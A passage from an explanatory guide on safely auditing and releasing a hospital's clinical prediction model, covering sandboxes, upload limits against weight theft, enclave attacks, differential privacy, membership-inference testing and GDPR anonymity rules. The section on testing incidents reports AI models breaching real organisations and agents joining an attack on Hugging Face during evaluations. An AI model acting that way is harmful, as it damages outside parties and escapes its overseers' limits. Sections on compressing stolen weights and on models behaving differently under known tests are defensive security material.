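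These limits have failed when one customer posed as many, as in the alleged distillation campaigns against Claude, and when an answer contained more than the developer realised. They also fail if someone steals a user's credentials. Hurel and colleagues cite an August 2025 attack on Drift, a chatbot that businesses connect to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers stole the tokens that gave Drift access, then used them to copy large volumes of customer data.

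Besides predictions, a research interface can offer internal activations or further training. The hospital would then have to consider what each extra output reveals. Suppose it lets an auditor read the weighted sums in the network's first layer. If the network has 20 inputs, the auditor could work out every weight in that layer with the same 21 queries that would copy a logistic regression, even though the interface never shows the weights.

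Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction but say that giving an auditor a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a serious risk. A rule against sharing weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a model. Casper and colleagues recommend a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

### A sandbox for submitted code

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors write their tests using mock versions of the model and data, then submit the tests to be run on the real model and data. The hospital could give the company a network with the same architecture but random weights, along with some invented patient records. The company would develop its code on these and send it to the hospital.

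Hospital staff would read the code and run it on a separate machine that holds the real model and only the patient records the test needs. The machine would have no internet connection, and the code could write only to a results folder. When the code finished, a program would check the size and format of the results, and a person would check their contents. Staff would release the approved results and wipe the machine before the next job.

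The hospital has to trust the isolation and the people checking the results. The company has to trust that the hospital really ran the code, and ran it on the model it uses for patients rather than a cleaned-up copy. Sending the code also shows the hospital what the company is testing. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know about a test can change how their model behaves on it without fixing the underlying problem.

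Isolation has failed at several hosting companies. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes a flaw in Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models. If a team deployed a malicious model from a public repository, an attacker could use it to steal the team's other models, including adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a language model).

In 2024, the security firm Wiz reported two cases in which one customer's code could have gained access to other customers' data. Its researchers uploaded a malicious pickle model to Hugging Face and had the site's service load it. Weak settings in the underlying cluster then let them gain privileges that could have exposed other customers' models. They also uploaded a malicious program to Replicate, another hosting company, and reached a shared queue that carried customers' requests. An attacker could have used that access to read or alter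 other customers' results. Both companies fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them.

In both cases, the host ran a stranger's code on systems that other customers also used. The hospital has few outside users, so it could give each one a separate machine.

### How much can leave?

A reviewer may not notice parameters hidden in a results file, so the hospital can also limit how much data leaves in total. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes over its network, however they attack it.

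The number of days a thief needs is

T = cM / (sB)

where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, B is the amount of data allowed out each day, and s is the share of it that the thief can use. At two bytes per parameter, the hospital's network takes up 20 megabytes. With a limit of 1 megabyte a day, no compression and full use of the allowance, it could leak in 20 days. A 200-gigabyte language model would take 200,000 days, or about 550 years.

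Compression shortens these times. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief can compress a model more heavily than its owner would, because the thief can repair much of the damage with further training. They claim that compression of 16 to 100 times is possible with little loss. That would cut 550 years to between 5.5 and 34 years.

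Their tests support the lower end of that range better than the upper end. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After further training, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, down from 56.5%. The larger Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though it received much less further training. The most extreme figures come from comparing a larger model's compressed weights with the originals, without fully testing what the compressed model could do.

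Brown and colleagues also consider a thief who has broken into a company's servers to steal a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. The thief controls 200,000 user accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and can hide stolen data in a tenth of that text. By their formula, the theft would take 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2% to 83%.

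A small network might not compress as well as a language model, but even rounding each parameter to four bits would reduce the hospital's network to 5 megabytes, which could leak in five days.

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This assumption is reasonable for a network that is useless without all its layers, but not if the valuable part is small. Suppose the hospital customised a public 200-gigabyte model with a 100-megabyte adapter. A thief could download the public model and would only need to steal the adapter, which would take 100 days.

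The assumption is also wrong for patient records. At 1 kilobyte each, 1,000 records could leak every day, and all 10,000 in ten days. Revealing whether a particular politician was a patient takes a single bit. A data limit can protect a large model, but the hospital still needs output checks to protect its patients.

But the hospital can set a limit far below 1 megabyte. A probability rounded to two decimal places fits in one byte, so 1,000 answers a day need only about a kilobyte, ignoring the data used to deliver them. At that rate, the uncompressed network would take about 55 years to leak. The hospital would have to count everything that leaves the machine toward the limit, including error messages and logs.

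Language-model companies have to send out far more data. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests placing a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The protected model would send only enough information to correct the weaker model's predictions. The author gave such a scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of being a useful extra defence.

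He also suggests regularly rearranging the parameters without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues showed that a thief could undo a version of this for one layer using few resources, though recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hopes eventually to make them strict enough that even a thief who had broken into its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights before being detected. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing such limits in hardware, so that they still hold if monitoring software fails. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that every message leaving the server must correspond to an incoming request.

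### Hardware that proves which code is running

Some processors can keep a program's memory secret from the machine's owner in a protected area called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment (unrelated to a trusted research environment). This could allow the company to run the hospital's network on its own machine without being able to read the weights.

The hospital and the company agree on a program that will load the model and answer queries. The company starts the program inside the enclave. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key held in the chip, which produces a report called an attestation. The hospital checks that the hash matches the agreed program and that the signature came from a genuine chip. It then sends the encrypted model and releases the decryption key to the enclave, which runs the model and returns only its answers.

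If the model runs on the hospital's machine, the company can also use an attestation to check that its code ran unchanged on a model with the agreed hash. That would settle the company's doubt about the sandbox. Both sides then have to trust the chipmaker and the agreed program. An attestation shows which program is running, but the program could still have a flaw that leaks the weights.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves. The attacker inserts a small device between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data that passes between them. CyberInsider reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the core of the machine's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

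The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same place always produces the same encrypted data. The attacker can work out secret keys by watching for repeated patterns. According to The Hacker News (2025), the keys sometimes included the attestation keys of fully updated machines.

The company could use an attestation key to sign a false report that the agreed program was running in an enclave. The hospital would check the signature, find it valid and send the decryption key to an ordinary program that could save the weights. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, which run most large models. SecurityWeek explains that attackers could use the stolen keys to run AI workloads without any enclave protection.

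Two other attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Both companies regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what their enclaves are meant to prevent.

The attack requires physical access, so an outsider is unlikely to carry it out, but the machine's owner could do so easily. An enclave is therefore weakest when the hospital's model runs on the company's own hardware, which is where the hospital would most like to use one. It offers better protection in a large cloud provider's data centre, where neither the hospital nor the company can touch the machine, though both would have to trust the provider's staff and physical security.

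Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

### Testing incidents and embedded evaluators

A sandbox for testing a capable AI model also has to protect everyone else from the model. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of them published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July.

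Anthropic responded by halting external cybersecurity evaluations (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An environment that mistakenly lets a model reach the internet could also let an attacker send out stolen weights, so blocking outgoing connections by default reduces both risks.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. As of early October 2026, the plans for embedded evaluators therefore depend on the companies' own promises.

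Working at the developer's premises could give evaluators the fullest access possible without the developer releasing the model. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. An on-site evaluator could examine the weights directly and change her tests as she worked, without waiting for staff to approve each program. The developer would have to trust her not to pass on what she learned, much as it trusts its own employees, but she would still be using machines that the developer controls.

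## How can leakage be limited and tested before release?

If the hospital decides to send the company a copy of its model, it has to deal with leakage first. It can train the model in ways that limit how much any one patient affects it, and it can attack the finished model to see what patient information it reveals. One training method, differential privacy, mathematically guarantees such a limit, but a strong guarantee usually makes the model less accurate. Attack tests don't affect accuracy, but passing them is weaker evidence of privacy than a mathematical guarantee.

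### Choices before training

A network that never receives postcodes or exact admission dates can't memorise them. If 20 of the 40 fields in the hospital's table predict readmission almost as well as the full set, the developers can drop the rest. An attacker then needs fewer facts about a patient to test whether she was in the data, but more patients look alike in the remaining fields, so a match reveals less about any one of them. DARE UK also suggests grouping values until the training data is k-anonymous, though it expects this to be impractical for many projects.

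*Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) groups models by the kind of output they produce. When a trusted research environment (TRE) encounters an unfamiliar algorithm, it then only has to agree with the researchers on which group the algorithm belongs to. If a model stores training records, the TRE can have the researchers anonymise the training data and remove stored records where possible, or it can let trusted users query the model without releasing it. For other groups, staff may have to simulate attacks to estimate the risk.

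Safer settings may not reduce accuracy much. In 2023, Smith, Albashir and colleagues reported in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* that they could predict which tree-based models were "unnecessarily risky", meaning among the most disclosive configurations of their type. This risk was only weakly correlated with accuracy, so developers should often be able to find a safer configuration that predicts about as well.

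For a neural network, the usual precaution is regularisation. One common form adds a penalty to the loss,

λ Σ θⱼ²

where the θⱼ are the parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fitting one odd patient exactly tends to require large parameters, and the penalty discourages them. Developers can also stop training once the loss on held-back patients begins to rise. Measures like these made membership inference much weaker in Jebreel and Sánchez's tests.

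The hospital could also train on synthetic data, which are records of invented patients generated from a statistical model of the real ones. This shifts some of the risk to the generator, which can reproduce real patients' records if it is overfitted. DARE UK therefore advises TREs to treat synthetic data as personal data, and to release a generator only if its training was differentially private.

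### What differential privacy guarantees

Let D and D′ be two versions of the training data that differ only in whether they include one particular patient's record. Private training involves random choices, so each version could lead to many different models. A training program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

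*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) applies this definition to medical images. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including a patient's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. The allowance δ covers rare results that break this limit. It has to be very small because, with 10,000 patients, a δ of 1/10,000 would permit a program that publishes one randomly chosen patient's entire record.

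Differential privacy is a property of the training program, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting the finished model. It also requires randomness. If training always produced the same model from the same data, an attacker who knew all the other records could run the program with and without the patient's record and see which result matched the released model. For the same reason, an exact average is not differentially private, and DARE UK points out that a minimum cell count of five doesn't provide differential privacy at any ε.

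Neural networks usually get their guarantee from DP-SGD, which changes each training step. For each patient in a batch, the program calculates the change to the parameters that would best reduce the loss on her record. It shortens, or "clips", any change longer than a limit C to length C. It then adds up the changes, adds random noise in proportion to C to every parameter, and divides by the number of patients in the batch. For example, if C is 4 and the change for the 19-year-old with the rare metabolic disease has length 40, the program shortens it to 4, and the noise helps to hide what remains. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss from all the steps to give the total ε.

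The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "she was in the data". If her record was included, the probability of getting one of those models is the attack's true positive rate T. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate F. Therefore

T ≤ e^ε F + δ

Applying the same argument to the answer "she was not in the data" gives a second limit, T ≤ 1 − (1 − F − δ)/e^ε, which matters when ε is large. The table uses whichever limit is lower, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ. Its last column assumes that 1% of the people tested were in the training data, as in the hospital's region.

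| ε | Highest possible true positive rate | Highest share of accusations that could be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 6 | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 91% |

A differential privacy guarantee with ε = 1 ensures that even a perfect attacker learns very little about whether someone was a patient, but one with ε = 8 does not rule out an attack that finds almost every patient.

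These limits apply to each record, and one person may have several. If the hospital's table has a row for each admission, the ε for a patient with four admissions is roughly four times the stated value. One of the models in the medical imaging study has a guarantee of ε = 7.93 for each chest X-ray, so the guarantee is weaker for a patient with several X-rays. Differential privacy also doesn't hide general patterns, which an insurer could still exploit.

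### What does it cost in accuracy?

Noise is a bigger problem for large models. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so the noise's total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while clipping keeps the useful signal no longer than C. If the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of C before averaging, the ratio of noise to the largest possible signal in one step is about

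√d / B

where d is the number of parameters and B is the number of patients in the batch. With batches of 500, the ratio is about 6.3 for the hospital's 10-million-parameter network and 0.009 for a logistic regression with 21 parameters. Large networks can still learn, because the noise partly cancels out over many steps and much of it falls on parameters that hardly affect the predictions. But this explains the interest in training fewer parameters, the subject of *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026).

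A large recent example of differentially private training is VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it from scratch with ε = 2 and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee covers single passages of 1,024 tokens, so it doesn't fully protect a fact repeated across many passages.

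Developers can reduce the loss by starting from a model someone else trained on public data and using private training only for the last stage. The medical imaging study compared starting from random weights, models trained on public photographs, and models trained on chest X-rays, with privacy budgets from ε ≤ 1 to ε ≤ 9. According to its title, the choice of starting data affected the balance between privacy and accuracy more than the training objective did. But one of the starting models was trained on chest X-rays without any privacy protection. If the hospital trained a starting model this way on its own patients' scans, the guarantee from the later private training would not cover those patients.

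Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that differentially private training reduces accuracy most for groups that are rare in the data. Clipping affects unusual records most, so the network would learn least about patients like the 19-year-old. This helps protect her privacy but also makes the model less accurate at predicting her outcome.

### Is a large ε worth having?

Many developers choose an ε of around 8 to keep accuracy acceptable. They argue that the real protection is much better than the table suggests, because the guarantee assumes an attacker who knows every other record and watches every training step, whereas the company would see only the finished model.

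DARE UK accepts that values of ε above 1 help in practice, but says that no theoretical bound applies there, so TREs still have to test the model. This overstates the problem at ε = 2 or 3, where the formula still gives a useful limit, but the advice to test is sound at ε = 8. DARE UK also cites research on federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without pooling their data. In that research, ordinary measures against overfitting balanced privacy and accuracy better than differential privacy did.

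Feng and Tramèr used tampered pretrained models to bring real leakage close to the theoretical worst case, which weakened the optimistic view that it stays well below that level. A large ε is therefore better treated as strong regularisation than as a guarantee, and the hospital has to measure its effect.

DARE UK's guidance on differential privacy is not entirely consistent. It says that developers should always use a private version of a training method if one exists, but also that the added noise typically reduces accuracy by an unacceptable amount. Its example settings for support vector machines require ε to be at least 10. Lower values give more privacy, so a rule meant to protect patients would set a maximum instead, and custodians should check this one before copying it.

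### Attack tests and the routine around them

An attack test needs one group of patients whose records trained the model and another group whose records did not. GRAIMATTER therefore recommends that a TRE withhold some of the data from the researchers. Staff should divide the data by patient, because one person's admissions could otherwise end up in both groups. They also need to know exactly which rows the researchers used for training.

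Staff first run the model on the held-back patients. If it does much worse than the researchers reported, it has probably overfitted. Staff then check the file's size, which should normally be far smaller than the training data. The hospital's network would fail this check, since its parameters take up 40 megabytes and the 10,000 one-kilobyte training records take up only 10 megabytes. DARE UK makes an exception for large neural networks, but the developers would have to justify the size.

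GRAIMATTER also recommends that staff read the training code to confirm that data preparation hasn't added records without agreement or changed some records but not others. A simple count of the records could expose the several hundred invented patients that the contractor used to plant a backdoor.

SACRO-ML is free software that automates much of this work. Its SafeModel component adds checks to standard machine-learning tools, according to *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022). Before training, SafeModel compares the researcher's settings with limits that the TRE keeps in a protected file. For instance, it warns against letting a decision tree have end points with a single patient, which the usual software allows. Researchers can override a warning, but the report to the output checkers records that they did.

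The other component attacks the trained model. It includes LiRA (the likelihood-ratio attack) and the worst-case membership attack from GRAIMATTER's experiments. It also tries to fill in a missing fact for each patient. A numerical guess counts as correct if it falls within 10% of the true value, such as 18 to 22 days for a 20-day stay. If no single answer stands out, the attack makes no guess. Because the attacks can work from saved predictions, staff can test models written in other programming languages.

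The SACRO project reported in 2023 that TREs had successfully tried its tools on real models awaiting release. It had also added tests based on traditional disclosure rules, such as a check for groups within a model that contain too few people. These tests suit tree-based models best, and the project left more complex models for later work.

RELEASE-AI places such tests within a longer process, which Crespi-Boixader and colleagues divide into design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. They mark each of their 28 statements as something the responsible person must, should or could do, so that a small TRE can focus on the greatest risks. They also sort projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. A psychiatric model that anyone could download would presumably rank higher than a readmission model licensed to one company. An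 earlier account, *RELEASE-AI protecting sensitive data across the AI lifecycle* (2025), also covers monitoring after deployment.

The Eastern England Secure Data Environment turned this approach into working procedures in March 2026. Researchers use SafeModel during development, document the model's purpose and training, and submit the required files. Output checkers then use the attack results to decide whether to release the model, send it back for revision, or refuse it because the risk is too high.

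These procedures came out of a 14-month trial called VISTA, led by Cambridge University Hospitals. According to DARE UK's *VISTA accelerating the safe use of AI in health data research*, the trial chose test cases in heart failure and cardiometabolic disease, tried SACRO-ML on sample models, and enabled projects that had not been feasible before. An account by Clarke and others says the checks fit into research without disrupting it, though users needed clearer guidance. The trial is good evidence that TRE staff can run the tools, but it doesn't show how many leaky models the tools would miss. Measuring that would require testing them on models with known leaks.

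### The hospital's model under review

Suppose the hospital has records for 12,000 patients. Its disclosure team holds back 2,000, and the developers train on the other 10,000. There is no agreed standard for passing, so the team sets two rules before testing. First, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA may find no more than 0.3% of the training patients. Second, no individual patient may be identifiable in more than 5% of the models trained with her record.

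The second rule requires repeated training, so the team trains 256 models, each on a random half of the 10,000 patients. Each patient's data is therefore used to train about 128 of the models. The team then attacks each model in turn, using the others as shadow models, and counts how often the attack identifies each patient. These attacks also produce over a million scores for non-members. The 2,000 held-back patients alone would give only two false positives at a rate of 0.1%, too few to set a reliable threshold.

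The developers submit three models in turn. The results below are invented, but they follow the patterns in the published experiments.

| | Original network | Smaller network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 million | 20,000 | 21 |
| Average loss on training patients | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Average loss on held-back patients | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Training patients found at 0.1% false positives | 5% (500 people) | 0.4% (40 people) | 0.1% (10 people) |
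| Patients over the 5% individual limit | 600 | 12 | None |
| Decision | Revise | Revise | Release |

The original network has clearly overfitted, so the team sends it back to the developers, who shrink it, add regularisation and stop training earlier. The smaller network predicts better for new patients and exposes far fewer of those in its training data. It still narrowly fails the first rule, and the attack can identify 12 patients too often, including the 19-year-old.

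The developers offer to delete those 12 records and train again. But in 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that removing the most exposed records from a training set leaves others newly exposed, which they called the privacy onion effect. Once the 19-year-old's record is removed, the next most unusual patient stands out more. The team therefore asks the developers to merge rare diagnoses into broader groups, so that every category covers at least ten patients, and to try a simpler model.

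The logistic regression predicts almost as well as the smaller network. LiRA identifies 0.1% of its training patients at a 0.1% false positive rate, which is no better than guessing. The team checks that the file holds 21 numbers and no patient records, then approves it for release. If the company needs the smaller network's slightly better predictions, the hospital can offer that network as a query service.

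### What does a passed test show?

The logistic regression passed because these attacks, run with 256 models and this data, detected no leakage. A better attack might succeed, so a test gives a minimum for how much a model leaks, while differential privacy gives a maximum.

The formula for differential privacy can turn a test result into the same units. Ignoring δ and sampling error, an attack with true positive rate T and false positive rate F shows that

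ε ≥ log(T / F)

For the original network, T was 5% and F was 0.1%, so ε was at least log 50, or 3.9. If the developers had claimed ε = 1, the test would have proved that their privacy code was faulty. For the logistic regression, T and F were equal, so the test shows only that ε is at least zero.

An ordinary logistic regression has no finite ε, because the same data always give the same weights. Someone who had the other 9,999 records could fit the model with and without the last patient and find out for certain whether she was included. Almost nobody outside the hospital could do this, so it may not matter much in practice, but it shows that a model with no measurable leakage can still lack a mathematical guarantee.

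The name "worst-case attack" also overstates what the attack can show. Smith and colleagues say it gives an upper bound on risk because the attacker learns from the target model's own outputs for known members and non-members. No attacker could know more about those outputs, but a different method of analysing them might still reveal more. Unlike LiRA, the worst-case attack doesn't adjust for how hard each patient is to predict, so LiRA may identify unusual patients whom the worst-case attack misses, and running both is safer than relying on either.

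The hospital's first rule covers patients as a group, so a model could meet it while exposing the same 30 people every time. DARE UK warns against relying on averages for this reason. The individual rule protects the patient most at risk, but only against this attack, and training 256 copies of a large language model would be far too expensive. For such a model, the hospital could instead add a few very unusual invented patients to the training data and check whether an attack finds them. If it doesn't, real patients are probably even safer, provided the invented ones are the easiest to find.

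Staff still have to check separately for records that someone has hidden in the parameters on purpose.

### Retraining and repeated releases

The hospital will want to update its model, and the recipient can compare each new version with the old one. GRAIMATTER didn't examine this kind of differencing, though DARE UK notes that two models together can reveal facts that neither reveals alone.

Simple models are vulnerable here too. Suppose a patient withdraws her consent and the hospital refits the logistic regression without her. If θ is the old list of weights and θ′ the new one, then to a close approximation

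H(θ′ − θ) = (p − y)x

where x is her record, y is her outcome, p is the probability the old model gave her, and H is a table that depends on the other patients. The company can estimate H from similar patients of its own. The intercept acts as an input that always equals 1, so its entry on the right-hand side is just p − y. Dividing the other entries by that one gives her record. Martin Bertran and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind in 2024 and recovered deleted records from simple models almost perfectly.

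This weakens one argument for treating regression coefficients as safe, namely that differencing fails when one patient changes every coefficient at once. But one patient in 10,000 typically moves a weight by less than a thousandth, so rounding the weights to two decimal places would usually hide her effect. The hospital can also batch updates. If 500 patients join and 20 leave between versions, comparing the versions reveals only their combined effect, although a very unusual patient might still stand out.

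With differential privacy, the privacy losses from separate releases add up. A patient whose data is used to train eight quarterly versions, each with ε = 1, has a total ε of up to 8, at which the formal guarantee provides almost no protection. More careful accounting can lower the total somewhat. Choosing among versions also adds to the privacy loss. In DARE UK's example, researchers break the guarantee by training 50 private models and releasing the one closest to a non-private model. DARE UK recommends that TRE staff choose the random seed for the final model without knowing how well that model performs.

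Attack tests have a similar weakness. If developers can keep adjusting and resubmitting a model, they may end up with one that passes the test without leaking any less. The disclosure team can guard against this by limiting attempts and saving some held-back patients for a final test.

The hospital also needs to keep a record of each model it releases, because recipients may keep old versions indefinitely. The *VISTA AI Risk Assessment Toolkit* includes a registry of approved models, and DARE UK recommends storing the data and code behind each release. Using these records, the disclosure team can test a new version against an attacker who holds all the earlier ones.

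## What do the law and data custodians require before a model leaves?

The hospital needs to know whether its logistic regression counts as personal data, even after the model has passed the disclosure team's tests. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Britain kept a very similar law after leaving the EU.

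If the model contains personal data, the company needs a lawful basis for holding it, must keep it secure, and may have to respond when patients ask to see or erase their data. The same duties apply to anyone the company gives the model to. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself but still covers the patient records that customers enter into it.

Whether the model contains personal data matters most if the hospital had no right to train on the records. A regulator could order the hospital to erase the training data or even the model. If the model contained personal data, the company would have to show that it had appropriately checked whether the hospital had used the records lawfully. If the model was anonymous, the hospital's breach shouldn't affect the company's use of it.

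### The European Data Protection Board's test

These consequences come from *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Ireland's regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered that it is not, and that regulators must decide case by case. A model designed to reveal its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if it meets two conditions:

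- The likelihood that someone could extract training patients' personal data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data. Regulators consider all the means the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, available technology and any other information an attacker could get. They also consider people who might obtain the model without permission.

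A support vector machine whose file contains patient records would clearly fail the extraction condition. The hospital's original network would probably fail the query condition, because an attack identified 500 of its training patients. The smaller network looks much safer on average, but it exposed 12 patients too often, and under the EDPB's test a low average risk doesn't make up for a high risk to a few people. The logistic regression has the best chance of passing.

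The test leaves open how accurate an attack must be to count. The EDPB partly addressed this in July 2026 in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Under the draft, an attack counts if its results are accurate enough for someone to distinguish a person from others and treat her differently. In one example, an attacker infers the salaries of all of an organisation's employees but gets only one right and can't tell which, so the attack doesn't count. The draft gives no percentage, so it's unclear whether an accusation of membership that is 34% likely to be right would count, though an insurer might act on it.

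The draft is clearer that an inference about a patient doesn't make the model personal data if it works equally well on a version trained without her record. The hospital could check this with the models it trained for its attack tests. An insurer's guesses from general patterns would not, on their own, bring the regression under the GDPR.

### What evidence regulators want

The EDPB lists evidence that regulators may ask for, without making any item compulsory. The list covers how the developers chose and reduced the training data, whether they used regularisation or differential privacy, and whether anyone reviewed the code. It also covers tests against known attacks, including membership inference, model inversion and the reconstruction of records. Passing a test counts as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

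The hospital should also record who tested the model, when and how, and what its data protection officer advised. The EDPB suggests documenting the ratio of training data to parameters. That ratio strengthens the case for the logistic regression and weakens it for the original network, which has far more parameters than patients.

The hospital needs good documentation because it has to demonstrate that the model is anonymous. If a regulator can't confirm this from the documentation, it may find that the hospital has failed in its duty to show compliance, even if nobody has extracted a patient's record from the model. Regulators may demand less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anybody can download. A model licensed to one company falls somewhere in between.

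### Do parameters contain personal data?

The EDPB's position lies between two earlier ones. In *Algorithms that remember* (2018), Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued that membership inference and model inversion could make some models personal data, because training is not always a one-way process. They presented this partly as a thought experiment and explored which rights it would give people over a model, such as erasure, which may require retraining.

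Hamburg's data protection authority took almost the opposite view of large language models in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that these models store no personal data, because they break text into tokens and keep only mathematical relationships between them. Storing a model would therefore not count as processing personal data. People could not demand that a developer erase their data from the model, but they would keep their rights over a system's inputs and outputs.

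Hamburg's description of the parameters is reasonable, but they could still contain personal data. Llama 3.1 70B stores relationships between tokens, as Hamburg describes, and it can reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book. If a model can reproduce a patient's discharge summary in the same way, how it stores the text makes little practical difference to her. The EDPB similarly holds that encoded information can still relate to a person if software can recover it. Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger, because an attack that takes disproportionate work may not be a means anyone is reasonably likely to use. But that has to be decided model by model, which is the EDPB's approach.

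The UK's Information Commissioner's Office is closer to the EDPB's position. Its guidance distinguishes models that contain personal data by design, such as support vector machines, from models that may leak it by accident. In its December 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI, it rejected the general claim that such models have no data protection implications because they don't "store" personal data. It also said more research was needed on when the risk arises. British custodians therefore have less detailed guidance on models than EU custodians, and the EU's rules don't bind them.

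### Can a model be anonymous for the company but not for the hospital?

A September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU made this argument more plausible. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), describes the ruling as clarifying what counts as personal data when someone passes coded data to a third party.

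According to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), the Court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. But the SRB still had to inform people of who would receive their data. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that this duty depends on the position of the collecting organisation when it collects the data.

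The ruling may help the hospital less than it seems to. The SRB could withhold the key linking codes to names, but a model that leaks its training data has no separate key for the hospital to withhold. The company could probably get the similar data needed for an attack, and its customers may hold the targeted patient's record.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the model can also count as personal data for the company if the company is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify patients. If the company runs the model only on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's ability to identify people determines the model's status for both.

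### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the people concerned, even if a potential later recipient could. A company with no means of attacking a model could then treat it as anonymous, even while planning to sell it to a company that could attack it.

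The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected in February 2026 that the proposal went further than the Court had. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* warns that people could lose transparency and security protections throughout a chain of companies. Member states deleted the new definition in a leaked draft from February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Europe Recalibrates* (2026).

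The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in its own *Digital Rulebook* (2026) that the position would keep the current definition of personal data and add an article, 25a, on when coded data is personal. The firm thinks this reflects the Court's ruling. The campaign group noyb thinks it would narrow the definition in practice, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

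None of this is law yet. On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament adopted its own position. For now, the hospital has to work with the existing definition, the Court's ruling and the draft guidelines.

### What custodians allow

Some custodians are stricter than the law. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) runs a TRE for data from long-running population studies. Its December 2025 policy, still current in March 2026, lets researchers bring models in if their application is approved. They may never take any AI model out, because participants' data might be embedded in the weights.

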